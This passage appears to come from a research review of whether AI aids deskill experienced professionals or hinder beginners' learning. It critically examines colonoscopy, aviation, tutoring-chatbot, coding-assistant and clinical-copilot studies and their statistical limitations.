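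Experiments give little support for the idea that stating uncertainty helps operators decide what to check. In Boyce and colleagues' study, a display that included uncertainty did not measurably improve participants' awareness. Bartlett and McCarley's participants did about as well when the aid did not show a number for the strength of its evidence. An operator may need to know what to do about the uncertainty. "Oil warmer than expected, cause unknown, check the fans before adding load" gives the engineer more to act on than a 6 per cent probability of failure.

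The experiments with markup and RoboLeader were also short. People typically spent six or seven minutes on a marked-up scenario, and Wright's participants worked with the agent for about an hour and a half. Neither experiment included a withdrawal test, so they can't show whether an engineer who had read eight-line summaries for a year could still read a full night's log and notice that the oil was four degrees too warm.

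## Do experienced professionals lose skill after working with an aid?

Experienced professionals sometimes do worse without an aid they have been using, but few studies have tested this, and their results conflict. After doctors in Poland began using an aid to find growths in the bowel, they found fewer on days without it than they had before. In Norway, experienced doctors who gave up a similar aid did about as well as before. Airline pilots seem to keep much of their ability to handle the controls, but have more trouble with the mental work that cockpit systems normally do.

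### Lower detection at four Polish clinics

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use software that marks possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

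Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The software switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare what the same endoscopists found without it in the three months or so before its introduction and the three months or so after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre, when staff were still getting used to the software.

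| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the aid arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, aid off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, aid on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

In the 1,443 unaided procedures, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower than before (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 47).

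The detection rate with the aid was 25.3%, about 3 points higher than in unaided colonoscopies during the later months but about 3 points lower than the 28.4% rate before the aid arrived. Either difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of these aids, because endoscopists in the unaided group may already have been performing below their former level. Zhou (2025) replies in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that this depends on whether the endoscopists in those trials had used an aid before.

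The study found no drop in detection of advanced adenomas, the type most likely to become cancer. Endoscopists found about 0.06 per colonoscopy in both periods. But advanced adenomas are rare, so the confidence interval is wide and includes a fall of almost half.

### What else changed that winter

The study had no group of endoscopists who worked through the same months without ever having the aid, so any other change between autumn and winter could have affected the result. In particular, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

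The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether a patient was over 60, but more than a third of the records were missing the reason for the examination. Zhou adds that it isn't clear whether the clinics assigned all the later unaided patients by date.

Endoscopists may also have been busier. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the near-doubling of procedures left doctors tired or short of time. The researchers had no record of how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were rushing. But the near-doubling was in diagnostic colonoscopies only. If these partly replaced screening examinations, the total workload grew by less than that.

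Whatever lowered the Polish endoscopists' detection seems to have affected the days with the aid on too. In an earlier randomised trial, the same software raised detection by about a fifth, so with the same patients and undiminished skill, the endoscopists should have reached about 34 per cent with the aid on. They reached only 25.3 per cent. A change in patients or workload could explain the shortfall, and so could a real loss of skill, because the endoscopist still steers the camera and judges what the software marks. The shortfall is harder to explain if doctors merely relaxed on days when the aid was off. This reasoning is weaker if the software does little in everyday practice, as some observational studies of similar aids suggest.

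Most of the fall occurred at two of the centres:

| Centre | Before the aid | Afterwards, aid off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean as a possible reason for the large falls at centres 1 and 3. The best centres' earlier rates may have been partly luck, which could explain why they fell furthest. But regression to the mean doesn't readily explain the average fall across all four centres, because there is no sign that the researchers chose them for their high rates. The loss was also uneven among the endoscopists, with the rate falling from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent for the five women and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent for the 14 men. A few people may therefore account for much of the result, so it is risky to assume that other endoscopists would react in the same way.

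Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Osmani suggests that the endoscopists may instead have changed their habits. An earlier experiment found that people moved their eyes less over colonoscopy images when software was marking the images, and someone used to waiting for marks might search less actively when there are none. In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable explanation called "skill reallocation". If software reliably spots growths, endoscopists might spend less effort watching for them and more exposing every part of the bowel lining.

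For a patient examined on a day without the aid, it makes no difference whether the cause is habit or lost skill. The cause matters to the clinic, because a habit might change back after a reminder or a few days of practice, whereas a lost skill might need retraining. The Polish data can't separate the two. In their reply to the letter, the Polish researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

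### No clear change in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics. They performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an aid, then with one, then without it again. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each before the trial. The other seven had performed between 100 and 1,000.

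The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which an endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. A polyp is any growth on the bowel lining, including adenomas.

| | Before the aid | With the aid | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced: rate | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Experienced: colonoscopies | 1,075 | 1,088 | 1,045 |
| Less experienced: rate | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
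| Less experienced: colonoscopies | 678 | 651 | 476 |

For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after the aid was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced (interval 0.76 to 1.12), which is not a significant change. Three of the six had lower rates than before the aid, and three had higher rates.

Much of the less experienced group's apparent improvement comes from a change in who performed the colonoscopies. Three members who had started with below-average rates performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, so colleagues with higher rates had more weight in the group's final result. Once the analysis allowed for differences between individuals, the odds ratio was only 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34). The numbers are too small to show whether doctors still in training keep what they gain with the aid.

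The estimate for experienced endoscopists isn't adjusted for changes in their patients. In the last phase they saw fewer patients returning for checks after earlier polyps or cancer, and endoscopists find polyps in about half of such patients. Based on the rates for each type of patient, the change in the reasons for examination would lower detection by about half a percentage point, which is half of the fall in the table. One experienced endoscopist also affects the average noticeably. This person's rate rose from 14.3 to 27.7 per cent, but they performed only 47 colonoscopies in the last phase. Without this person, the group's rate falls from 29.6 to 27.2 per cent, which could still easily be chance.

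All the endoscopists went through the phases in the same order, so the trial can't separate the effect of the aid from that of time. If they were improving anyway, for example because they knew that researchers were counting the polyps they found, the improvement could hide a loss of skill. Like the Polish study, the trial had no group that never used the aid, so neither study measures a lasting effect.

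The experienced Norwegian endoscopists also got no measurable benefit from the aid. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that they may have been unenthusiastic about it, and some found its sound signal disturbing. If they mostly ignored the software, they kept practising their own search, so removing it would have changed little. The trial would then be better evidence about the effects of having an aid available than about the effects of relying on one.

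### How far the two results disagree

The two results conflict less than they appear to. The Polish odds ratio has an interval from 0.53 to 0.89, and the Norwegian one from 0.76 to 1.12, so both are compatible with any value between 0.76 and 0.89. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two results agree, but a direct comparison of the odds ratios gives a *p*-value of about 0.07. That is some evidence of a real difference between the studies, though chance could also explain it.

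The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a modest loss of skill. At the lower end of its interval, an odds ratio of 0.76, the rate would fall from 28.3 per cent to about 23.1 per cent. That fall of about 5 points is nearly as large as the one in Poland.

One reason is that the trial was smaller than its purpose required. Pedersen and colleagues wanted an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in detection from 30 to 35 per cent in each experience group, and calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies per phase. The standard formula for comparing two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂, is:

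*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The number 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent limit for significance and 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance of success. With the researchers' figures, this gives:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2275) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370 per phase

The planned 688 is almost exactly half of that, perhaps because it came from a calculation for both phases together. With 688 colonoscopies per phase, the chance of detecting the expected rise would have been about 51 per cent. The team later increased the total to 5,000 and estimated the chance at 87 per cent, but the formula gives about 59 per cent if the procedures are divided equally between groups and phases.

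The experienced group was larger than planned. With just over 1,000 colonoscopies in each unaided phase, it had about a 75 per cent chance of revealing a 5-point fall from its starting rate, but only about a 35 per cent chance of revealing a 3-point one. These figures are somewhat too high because they were calculated as if the procedures were independent, although only six people performed them.

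The studies also counted different growths. The Polish rate includes adenomas of any size but excludes sessile serrated lesions, which are flat growths that can also become cancerous. The Norwegian rate includes these lesions but excludes any polyp under 5 millimetres. If endoscopists who had used an aid began to miss only the smallest adenomas, the Polish rate would fall and the Norwegian rate would stay level. The Polish result for advanced adenomas fits this explanation. Such a loss would also matter less to patients, because very small polyps seldom become cancer.

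Pedersen and colleagues prefer an explanation based on timing. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish endoscopists were still using the aid on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. In the experienced group, the average colonoscopy in the last phase took place about four months after the average one with the aid, so any loss might have worn off by then. Such a recovery would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill, but neither study tracked the same endoscopists closely enough after the aid was turned off to show one.

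### Three years with the aid

A longer Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it followed 53 endoscopists for three years and compared 4,712 colonoscopies performed with and without an aid in matched patients. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients before the study kept improving in their unaided work. Those with lower rates showed no significant change.

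An editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use of the aid doesn't deskill endoscopists. That claim is too strong, because the study had no group that never used the aid. Many doctors improve over three years through practice alone, so these doctors could have learned less with the aid than without it, even though their scores rose. The study also took place at a single centre, and its team included developers of the software, as the editorial acknowledges. The editorial also wrongly says that the loss in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but all 19 were highly experienced.

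There is even less evidence from the rest of medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, based on a search of four databases up to August 2026. Of its nine main studies, only the Polish one measured unaided skill after a period of AI use. Most of the other eight measured how well doctors or systems performed with AI in use, which can't show whether doctors lose skill. Sánchez selected the studies by judgement and didn't aim for a complete list, and the Norwegian trial isn't among them.

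### Which skills pilots keep

Airline pilots have worked with autopilots and computerised navigation for much longer than doctors have worked with AI. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised.

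Pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with the mental tasks of manual flight, including keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying.

These results only partly support Bainbridge, who thought a former expert might control a plant like a novice after years of watching screens. Pilots may keep their control skills because they still fly part of many flights by hand. But a map display shows the aircraft's position throughout the flight, so they may go for years without having to work it out. Lack of practice is a plausible cause of the pilots' weak skills, but the experiment tested each pilot at only one point in their career, so it doesn't show how good they used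 to be.

Manual flying skill can also decline. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand, using only basic instrument readings. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, followed the correct path less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience.

The two aviation studies conflict less than they first appear to, because a pilot may control an aircraft well enough to land safely and still deviate further from the ideal path than a colleague who lands every day. The comparison between long-haul and short-haul pilots reflects both how often they fly and how much they use automation. The Polish researchers cite Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that excessive automation has diminished pilots' manual skills, but too few landings would have a similar effect even in an aircraft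 with little automation.

A group of accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks by the time their employer removed an automated accounting system they had used for more than a decade. The information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila describes the case, which did not involve AI, in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a news article from *Nature*. Examples of an employer removing a system after so many years are rare.

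The accountants' system probably left them much less practice than the colonoscopy software leaves endoscopists, who still have to look at every part of the bowel. Similarly, the pilots did worst on tasks that the cockpit systems normally do completely. These results suggest that the risk of deskilling depends less on whether people have an aid than on whether they still do the relevant part of the work, but the studies differ in too many other respects to prove it.

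### Fear of losing skill

Lenharo reports a 2026 survey of US health-care workers in which 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried that over-reliance on AI would make them lose skills. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* surveyed lung specialists in several countries about the same risk, but neither survey tested participants' skills.

People may not know how well they would do without an aid, so asking whether they are worried is a poor substitute for testing them. Pilots who rarely fly by hand might fear that they have lost the skill, although Casner's participants mostly hadn't. They might be less aware of losing the ability to work out their position, since the map display normally gives them no reason to try. A doctor can also be anxious without an aid and perform as well as ever. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less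 skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, as saying that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". That discomfort might be a sign of lost skill, but it might equally come from working without a familiar tool.

Surveys can still be useful for choosing what to test. If endoscopists report that they search less carefully on days without the aid, a clinic could compare how long they inspect the bowel on days with and without it.

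Losing a skill also matters less when better technology has removed the need for it. In the same article, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can treat many of those complications without opening it. His argument doesn't yet apply to colonoscopy, because endoscopists must still find adenomas themselves when the software is off.

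## Do beginners learn less when an aid gives them the answers?

Beginners usually learn less when an aid gives them the answers. In several randomised experiments, people who practised with a chatbot or prediction tool later did worse without it than people who had practised alone, although they had usually done better while they had it. The more reliable estimates of the loss tend to be modest, and most come from sessions of an hour or less.

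Beginners have hardly any skill to lose, so the risk is that they learn less. All but one of the main experiments on beginners randomly assigned people to practise with or without an aid. These experiments therefore measure a lasting effect, though only over a short period.

### Better practice, worse results

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school students, in Turkey according to FutureEd, access to one of two mathematics aids or to neither. Both aids used GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT. One worked like ChatGPT, and the other was instructed to guide students through a problem without simply solving it.

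During practice, students with the open chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than students without AI, and students with the guided tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the open chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. These percentages are relative, so if the students without AI had averaged 40 out of 100 both times, the open chatbot would have raised practice grades to about 59 and lowered exam grades to about 33.

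The guided tutor did no significant harm, but Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that it didn't significantly improve exam results either. A teacher who looked only at practice grades would have concluded that both aids taught students a great deal, though neither measurably did.

Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, found a similar reversal in an investment game with 291 players. In each round, players saw advice from four imaginary experts and decided whether a market was in a high or low state. The experts' reliability followed a hidden pattern, which players could learn because the screen showed the right answer after every decision. For the first 30 of 60 decisions, about half the players also saw predictions from a machine-learning model that was right about 85 per cent of the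 time. The predictions then stopped without warning.

| Share of right decisions | First 30 | Last 30, no prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Players who had the prediction at first | 71.7% | 61.9% |
| Players who never had it | 60.2% | 65.1% |

Nobody had played the game before, so the 3.2-point gap at the end reflects missed learning rather than deskilling. Players without the prediction improved from 56 per cent in their first five decisions to 64 per cent by the end of the first half. Players with the prediction improved from 69 to 74 per cent, apparently by following it more often, and they did not get better at noticing when it was wrong.

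The *p*-value of under 0.01 makes the gap look more certain than it is, because the test treated every decision as independent though each player made 30 in that half. Over the whole game, the players who started with the prediction were still right more often (66.8 per cent of decisions against 62.7). The loss in the last 30 decisions would matter more if those were the important ones.

Programmers learned less with an AI assistant, and it didn't save them much time. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software engineers who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio as quickly as they could. Half of them could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. All of them then took a quiz without AI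 on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors, the skills someone needs to check AI-written code.

Engineers with the assistant scored 17 per cent lower on the quiz (*p* = 0.010). The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* gives the average scores as about 50 per cent with the assistant and 65 per cent without, so the gap is probably 17 percentage points. Average times were about 23 minutes with the assistant and 25 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some people asked up to 15 questions or spent more than 30 per cent of the available time writing them.

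The effect on the quiz was 0.74 standard deviations, but with only 52 people the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The engineers were also beginners only in a narrow sense. Anthropic, the AI company that employs Tamkin, describes them as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Someone learning to program for the first time might lose more learning, or might be unable to finish the tasks without help.

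### How large is the loss?

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger online experiments, each lasting about 15 minutes. In the first, people practised on 12 fraction problems. Some had a chatbot beside the problems. It was based on OpenAI's GPT-5 and already had each solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Everyone then tried three more problems without the chatbot. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. The second experiment repeated this with changes, and the third used reading questions.

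| Experiment | People in the analysis (AI / no AI) | Solved alone afterwards (AI / no AI) | Skipped (AI / no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 185 / 120 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 308 / 277 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3. Reading | 85 / 83 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions. But people with the chatbot could pass by copying its answers, even if they couldn't do fractions. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of 163 people without AI (26 per cent) and only 6 of 191 people with it (3 per cent).

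The exclusions alone could in principle have produced the whole gap between the groups. By a rough calculation, the group without AI would have had about 38 more members if the researchers had kept the same share of both groups. In the worst case, where none of those people solved any of the final problems, the group's average would have fallen from 74 to about 56 per cent, about the same as the 57 per cent average of the group that had used AI.

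The second experiment largely fixed the problem. Everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded those who solved none or failed the attention check. This excluded about 12 per cent of the people with AI and 13 per cent of those without. The researchers also gave the group without AI a panel of worked examples that disappeared before the final problems, so that both groups lost something from the screen.

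The gap shrank to 6 points but was still statistically significant (*p* = 0.019). On a test of three problems, that is one extra problem solved for every five or six people. The difference in skipping could be due to chance (*p* = 0.24). Among people who had solved all three easy problems, the gap in solving was 7 points.

One of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared during practice. Part of the gap may therefore come from people remembering that problem, which is easier if they worked it out themselves. A test with only new problems would have avoided this.

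In the third experiment, people read two short texts with different positions and chose how one author would respond to the other. They answered five practice questions, with or without the chatbot, and then three more alone. On those three, the chatbot group's solve rate was significantly lower, by 13 percentage points, and they skipped significantly more questions. Exclusions were again slightly uneven between the groups, but the gap was still 11 points after the researchers dropped the two lowest scorers in the AI group to equalize the group sizes. So the effect isn't limited to arithmetic, though its size is uncertain.

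### Does it matter how people use the aid?

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the chatbot. About 61 per cent said they had mainly used it to get answers, 27 per cent to get hints or clarifications, and 12 per cent said they hadn't used it. Those who mainly got answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who mainly got hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the 77 per cent in the group without AI.

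People chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so the results don't establish that answers do harm and hints don't. Those who asked for answers may have been less interested in fractions, or less willing to work at them, from the start. The three groups' scores on the three easy problems didn't differ significantly, but those scores are weak evidence of who will keep going when the problems get harder.

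Such comparisons can be misleading. People who had access to the chatbot but didn't use it solved 89 per cent of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the group without AI. Both groups had practised without a chatbot's help, so the chatbot can't explain the difference, which is too large to be likely by chance. People who choose not to use a chatbot are probably better at such problems, or more determined, than the average person. Liu and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't necessarily show cause and effect.

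The chatbot caused the 6-point gap between everyone offered it and everyone without it, because people were randomly assigned to the two groups. If the chatbot affected only the answer-seekers, it must have lowered their scores by about 10 points on average (6 ÷ 0.61). But it may also have raised or lowered the hint-seekers' scores. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to get hints and others to get answers.

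Shen and Tamkin's results could be misread in the same way, because the engineers had again chosen their own approach. The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the engineers who had the assistant into six patterns of use. In three patterns, people stayed mentally engaged, for example by asking only conceptual questions or by asking for explanations of the code, and average quiz scores ranged from 65 to 86 per cent. In the other three, which included leaving all the coding to the assistant, averages ranged from 24 to 39 per cent. With 26 people in six patterns, each average is based on only about four engineers.

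In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) influenced how much people used an aid by varying the points deducted for using it. In their experiment, 124 adults worked on puzzles in which they put six objects in order by following five logical rules. Everyone worked without the aid at first and again at the end. For 20 minutes in between, two groups could click a button that revealed the correct position of one object, while a third group had no button. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each click deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other.

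| Help in the middle phase | Average requests | Improvement, correct objects per minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.95 |
| Expensive | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| Cheap | 6.67 | 1.32 |

People improved less when help was easier to get, as expected if help replaces learning. But the differences are weak evidence. The difference between people with easy access to help and people with none was significant only under a lenient test, which checked for a difference in one direction and allowed a 10 per cent risk of a false alarm. About 40 per cent of the people who had a help button never pressed it, which made any effect harder to detect.

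Wu and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate each person's ability before and after the middle phase. Improvement was correlated with the share of time people spent working on a puzzle before asking for help, but not with how often they asked. This suggests that people can ask for help often and still learn if they try first. But people chose how long to try, so this finding has the same weakness as the comparison of answer-seekers and hint-seekers.

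In the investment game, players trusted the aid less if its first prediction happened to be wrong, as it was for 12 per cent of those who had the aid. These players overruled 25.9 per cent of the later predictions, compared with 20.4 per cent for the other players, even though the later predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Once the aid was removed, the players who had seen the early mistake made the right decision 65.4 per cent of the time, about as often as people who had never had the aid. The others did so 61.4 per cent of the time. An early mistake may therefore protect learning, and it did these players little harm while they had the aid. But only about 18 players saw an early mistake, and the difference narrowly misses statistical significance.

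### Do the losses last?

Liu and colleagues tested people as soon as the chatbot was gone, and say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days. In the investment game, the gap seemed to close quickly. It was 5 to 6 points in the first ten decisions after the prediction disappeared, and 1 point in the last five. Bauer and colleagues conclude that the players caught up, but neither group's scores showed a clear trend in the second half, so some of the narrowing may be chance. The game also showed the right answer after every decision, which makes it easier to catch up than in jobs where people seldom learn whether they were right.

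Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a training study in which people who could get AI help whenever they wanted were still at a disadvantage weeks after training ended.

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed people for a month. In three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed each one with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone. Of the 105 people who started, 67 completed the study and passed its attention checks.

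The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. When they judged new items immediately afterwards, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. Almost all of this decline was on fake items, which people increasingly judged to be real.

The scores from the start of each session are a better guide to whether people were losing skill, because they had been away from the chatbot for two weeks. These scores fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance (95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7). The steeper fall after each conversation may reflect tiredness, or a habit of waiting for the chatbot's verdict that wears off between sessions.

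Rani and colleagues had no group that judged the headlines without ever using the chatbot, so people might have become less accurate anyway, for example from boredom. The study therefore can't measure any lasting effect of the chatbot, but it does show that 12 conversations about particular headlines didn't make people measurably better at judging new ones.

A trainee radiologist or grid engineer may work with an aid for years. Small losses from each session could add up over that time, or learners could discover when they need to practise alone. None of these experiments ran long enough to show which is more likely.

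### Why beginners learn less

The simplest explanation is that people who get answers miss the practice that builds skill. Someone who solves a problem has to recall a method, apply it, and find out where it went wrong. Bauer and colleagues draw on ACT-R, a theory of the mind that divides learning a skill into two stages. People first reason from facts and examples they remember. With repeated attempts and feedback, they turn these into rules for what to do in a given situation, which they can apply with little thought. A student who copies an answer gets an example but doesn't make an attempt. Shen and Tamkin similarly attribute the higher scores of engineers who worked without AI to the errors they ran into and had to fix themselves.

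Liu and colleagues suggest that chatbots also make people less persistent. Someone who has been getting answers in seconds may come to find a few minutes' work slow and tiring. She then asks for help sooner, which makes working alone feel even harder.

People may also misjudge their own ability. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, students who used AI in Bastani and colleagues' experiment were too optimistic about their learning. In the misinformation study, 18 of the 67 participants started out sceptical of the chatbot and grew more confident in it. Some of them said it had taught them to spot fakes, although the group as a whole hadn't improved. A learner who mistakes the aid's success for her own has little reason to practise. Others may underestimate themselves. Liu and colleagues argue that people who never work alone don't find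 out what they are capable of, and so may give up on problems they could have solved.

Some of the experiments help to show whether people did worse because they had practised less or because they gave up more easily. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who had used the chatbot solved 6 percentage points fewer of the problems but skipped only 3 points more, so giving up can explain at most half of the gap, and the rest is wrong answers. In the investment game, players had to make every decision and earned money for correct ones. Those who had used the prediction still did worse, which also suggests that they lacked skill.

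The logic puzzle results also look more like a lack of practice than a loss of the will to persist. In the final phase, people who had been offered cheap help took an average of 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for those who had never been offered any, and both groups placed about the same number of objects correctly. People who had lost the will to persist would probably have spent less time and made more mistakes.

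Persistence may still matter, especially in the reading experiment, where people who had used the chatbot skipped 8 per cent of the questions and the others skipped 1 per cent. But participants' pay was guaranteed, so they had little reason to keep trying. Researchers could test whether this affected the result by paying half of the participants for each right answer in the unaided part. If the gap disappeared for those people, the chatbot would have reduced their effort rather than their skill.

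The effect of misjudging one's ability is harder to isolate, because none of these experiments changed what people believed about their own skill. Researchers could let people practise with an aid, test them briefly without it, and tell only half of them their scores. If those who knew their scores then chose to practise more and later did better than the others, misjudgement would be part of the reason people learn less with an aid.

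If lack of practice is the main cause, an aid should do less harm when learners still have to apply what it tells them. Some evidence supports this. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports that, in an experiment with 274 people, help written by ChatGPT raised mathematics scores by 17 per cent, while people without help gained about 2 per cent. Tsipursky also contrasts the mathematics students with customer-support agents, who seem to have kept some of their gains when their AI assistant was unavailable. Those agents could revise each suggested reply, see how the customer reacted, and try again with the next one.

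## Can people learn from an aid and keep what they learn?

People can learn from an aid and keep some of what they learn, but few studies have tested this with the aid switched off. The most encouraging evidence comes from customer-support agents during system failures and from professional Go players, who can't consult a program during tournament games. Clinicians in Kenya also seem to have learned something from a tool that checks their work, though it isn't clear how much of what they learned was medicine.

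### A tool that checks the clinician's own entries

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who study for three years and then do a one-year internship. In 2025 Penda introduced AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the electronic record while the clinician fills it in. Each time she finishes a section, such as the patient's history, the diagnosis or the prescription, the model returns a colour. Green means no concerns, and yellow marks a comment she can open or ignore. Red means serious concerns and opens a pop-up she has to acknowledge, but she can still leave her entry unchanged.

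In one example from OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. The copilot, AI Consult, flagged that the diagnosis didn't cover the anaemia, and the clinician added it. Unlike the people in earlier experiments who copied a chatbot's answers, she made her own diagnosis before finding out what it had missed.

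*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the tool from late January to mid-April 2025. Penda gave it to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, 57 with the tool and 49 without. Independent physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool then checked the records of 5,666 visits for errors.

In the last seven weeks, diagnostic errors were 16 per cent less common with the tool (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 24) and treatment errors 13 per cent less common (7 to 18). The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits, which implies diagnostic errors in roughly 29 per cent of visits with the tool and 35 per cent without it. The study's reported total is 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579, probably because someone swapped two digits.

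OpenAI funded this study, selected the physicians who rated the records, and took part in the analysis. Several of its employees were co-authors.

### Did clinicians learn medicine or learn to avoid alerts?

Clinicians with the tool got a red result on the first check of at least one section in 45 per cent of visits at the start of the study and 35 per cent by the end. The software ran the same checks for the other clinicians but hid the results, and their figure stayed between 45 and 50 per cent. A change in patients or in the software's settings would have affected both groups, so it can't easily explain the fall. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians with the tool had learned to avoid common mistakes without waiting for an alert.

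They may not have learned this from the software alone. Clinicians ignored many red alerts in the first month, so Penda began coaching them and discussing real alerts in training sessions. It also told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their colleagues. The gap between the groups developed mainly during these weeks, so the coaching may have mattered as much as the alerts.

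The red rate also depends on how the model rates what a clinician typed. For example, Penda had instructed the model to give a red alert when vital signs were missing. A clinician who used to measure temperature without recording it could avoid that alert by typing the number, without having learned any medicine. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it.

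Korom and colleagues raise a similar concern about the language models' ratings of the records, which showed a larger benefit than the physicians' ratings did. Treatment errors fell by 21.5 per cent in GPT-4.1's ratings and by 12.7 per cent in the physicians'. The researchers mention Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians who write for one language model may produce records that another language model rates highly.

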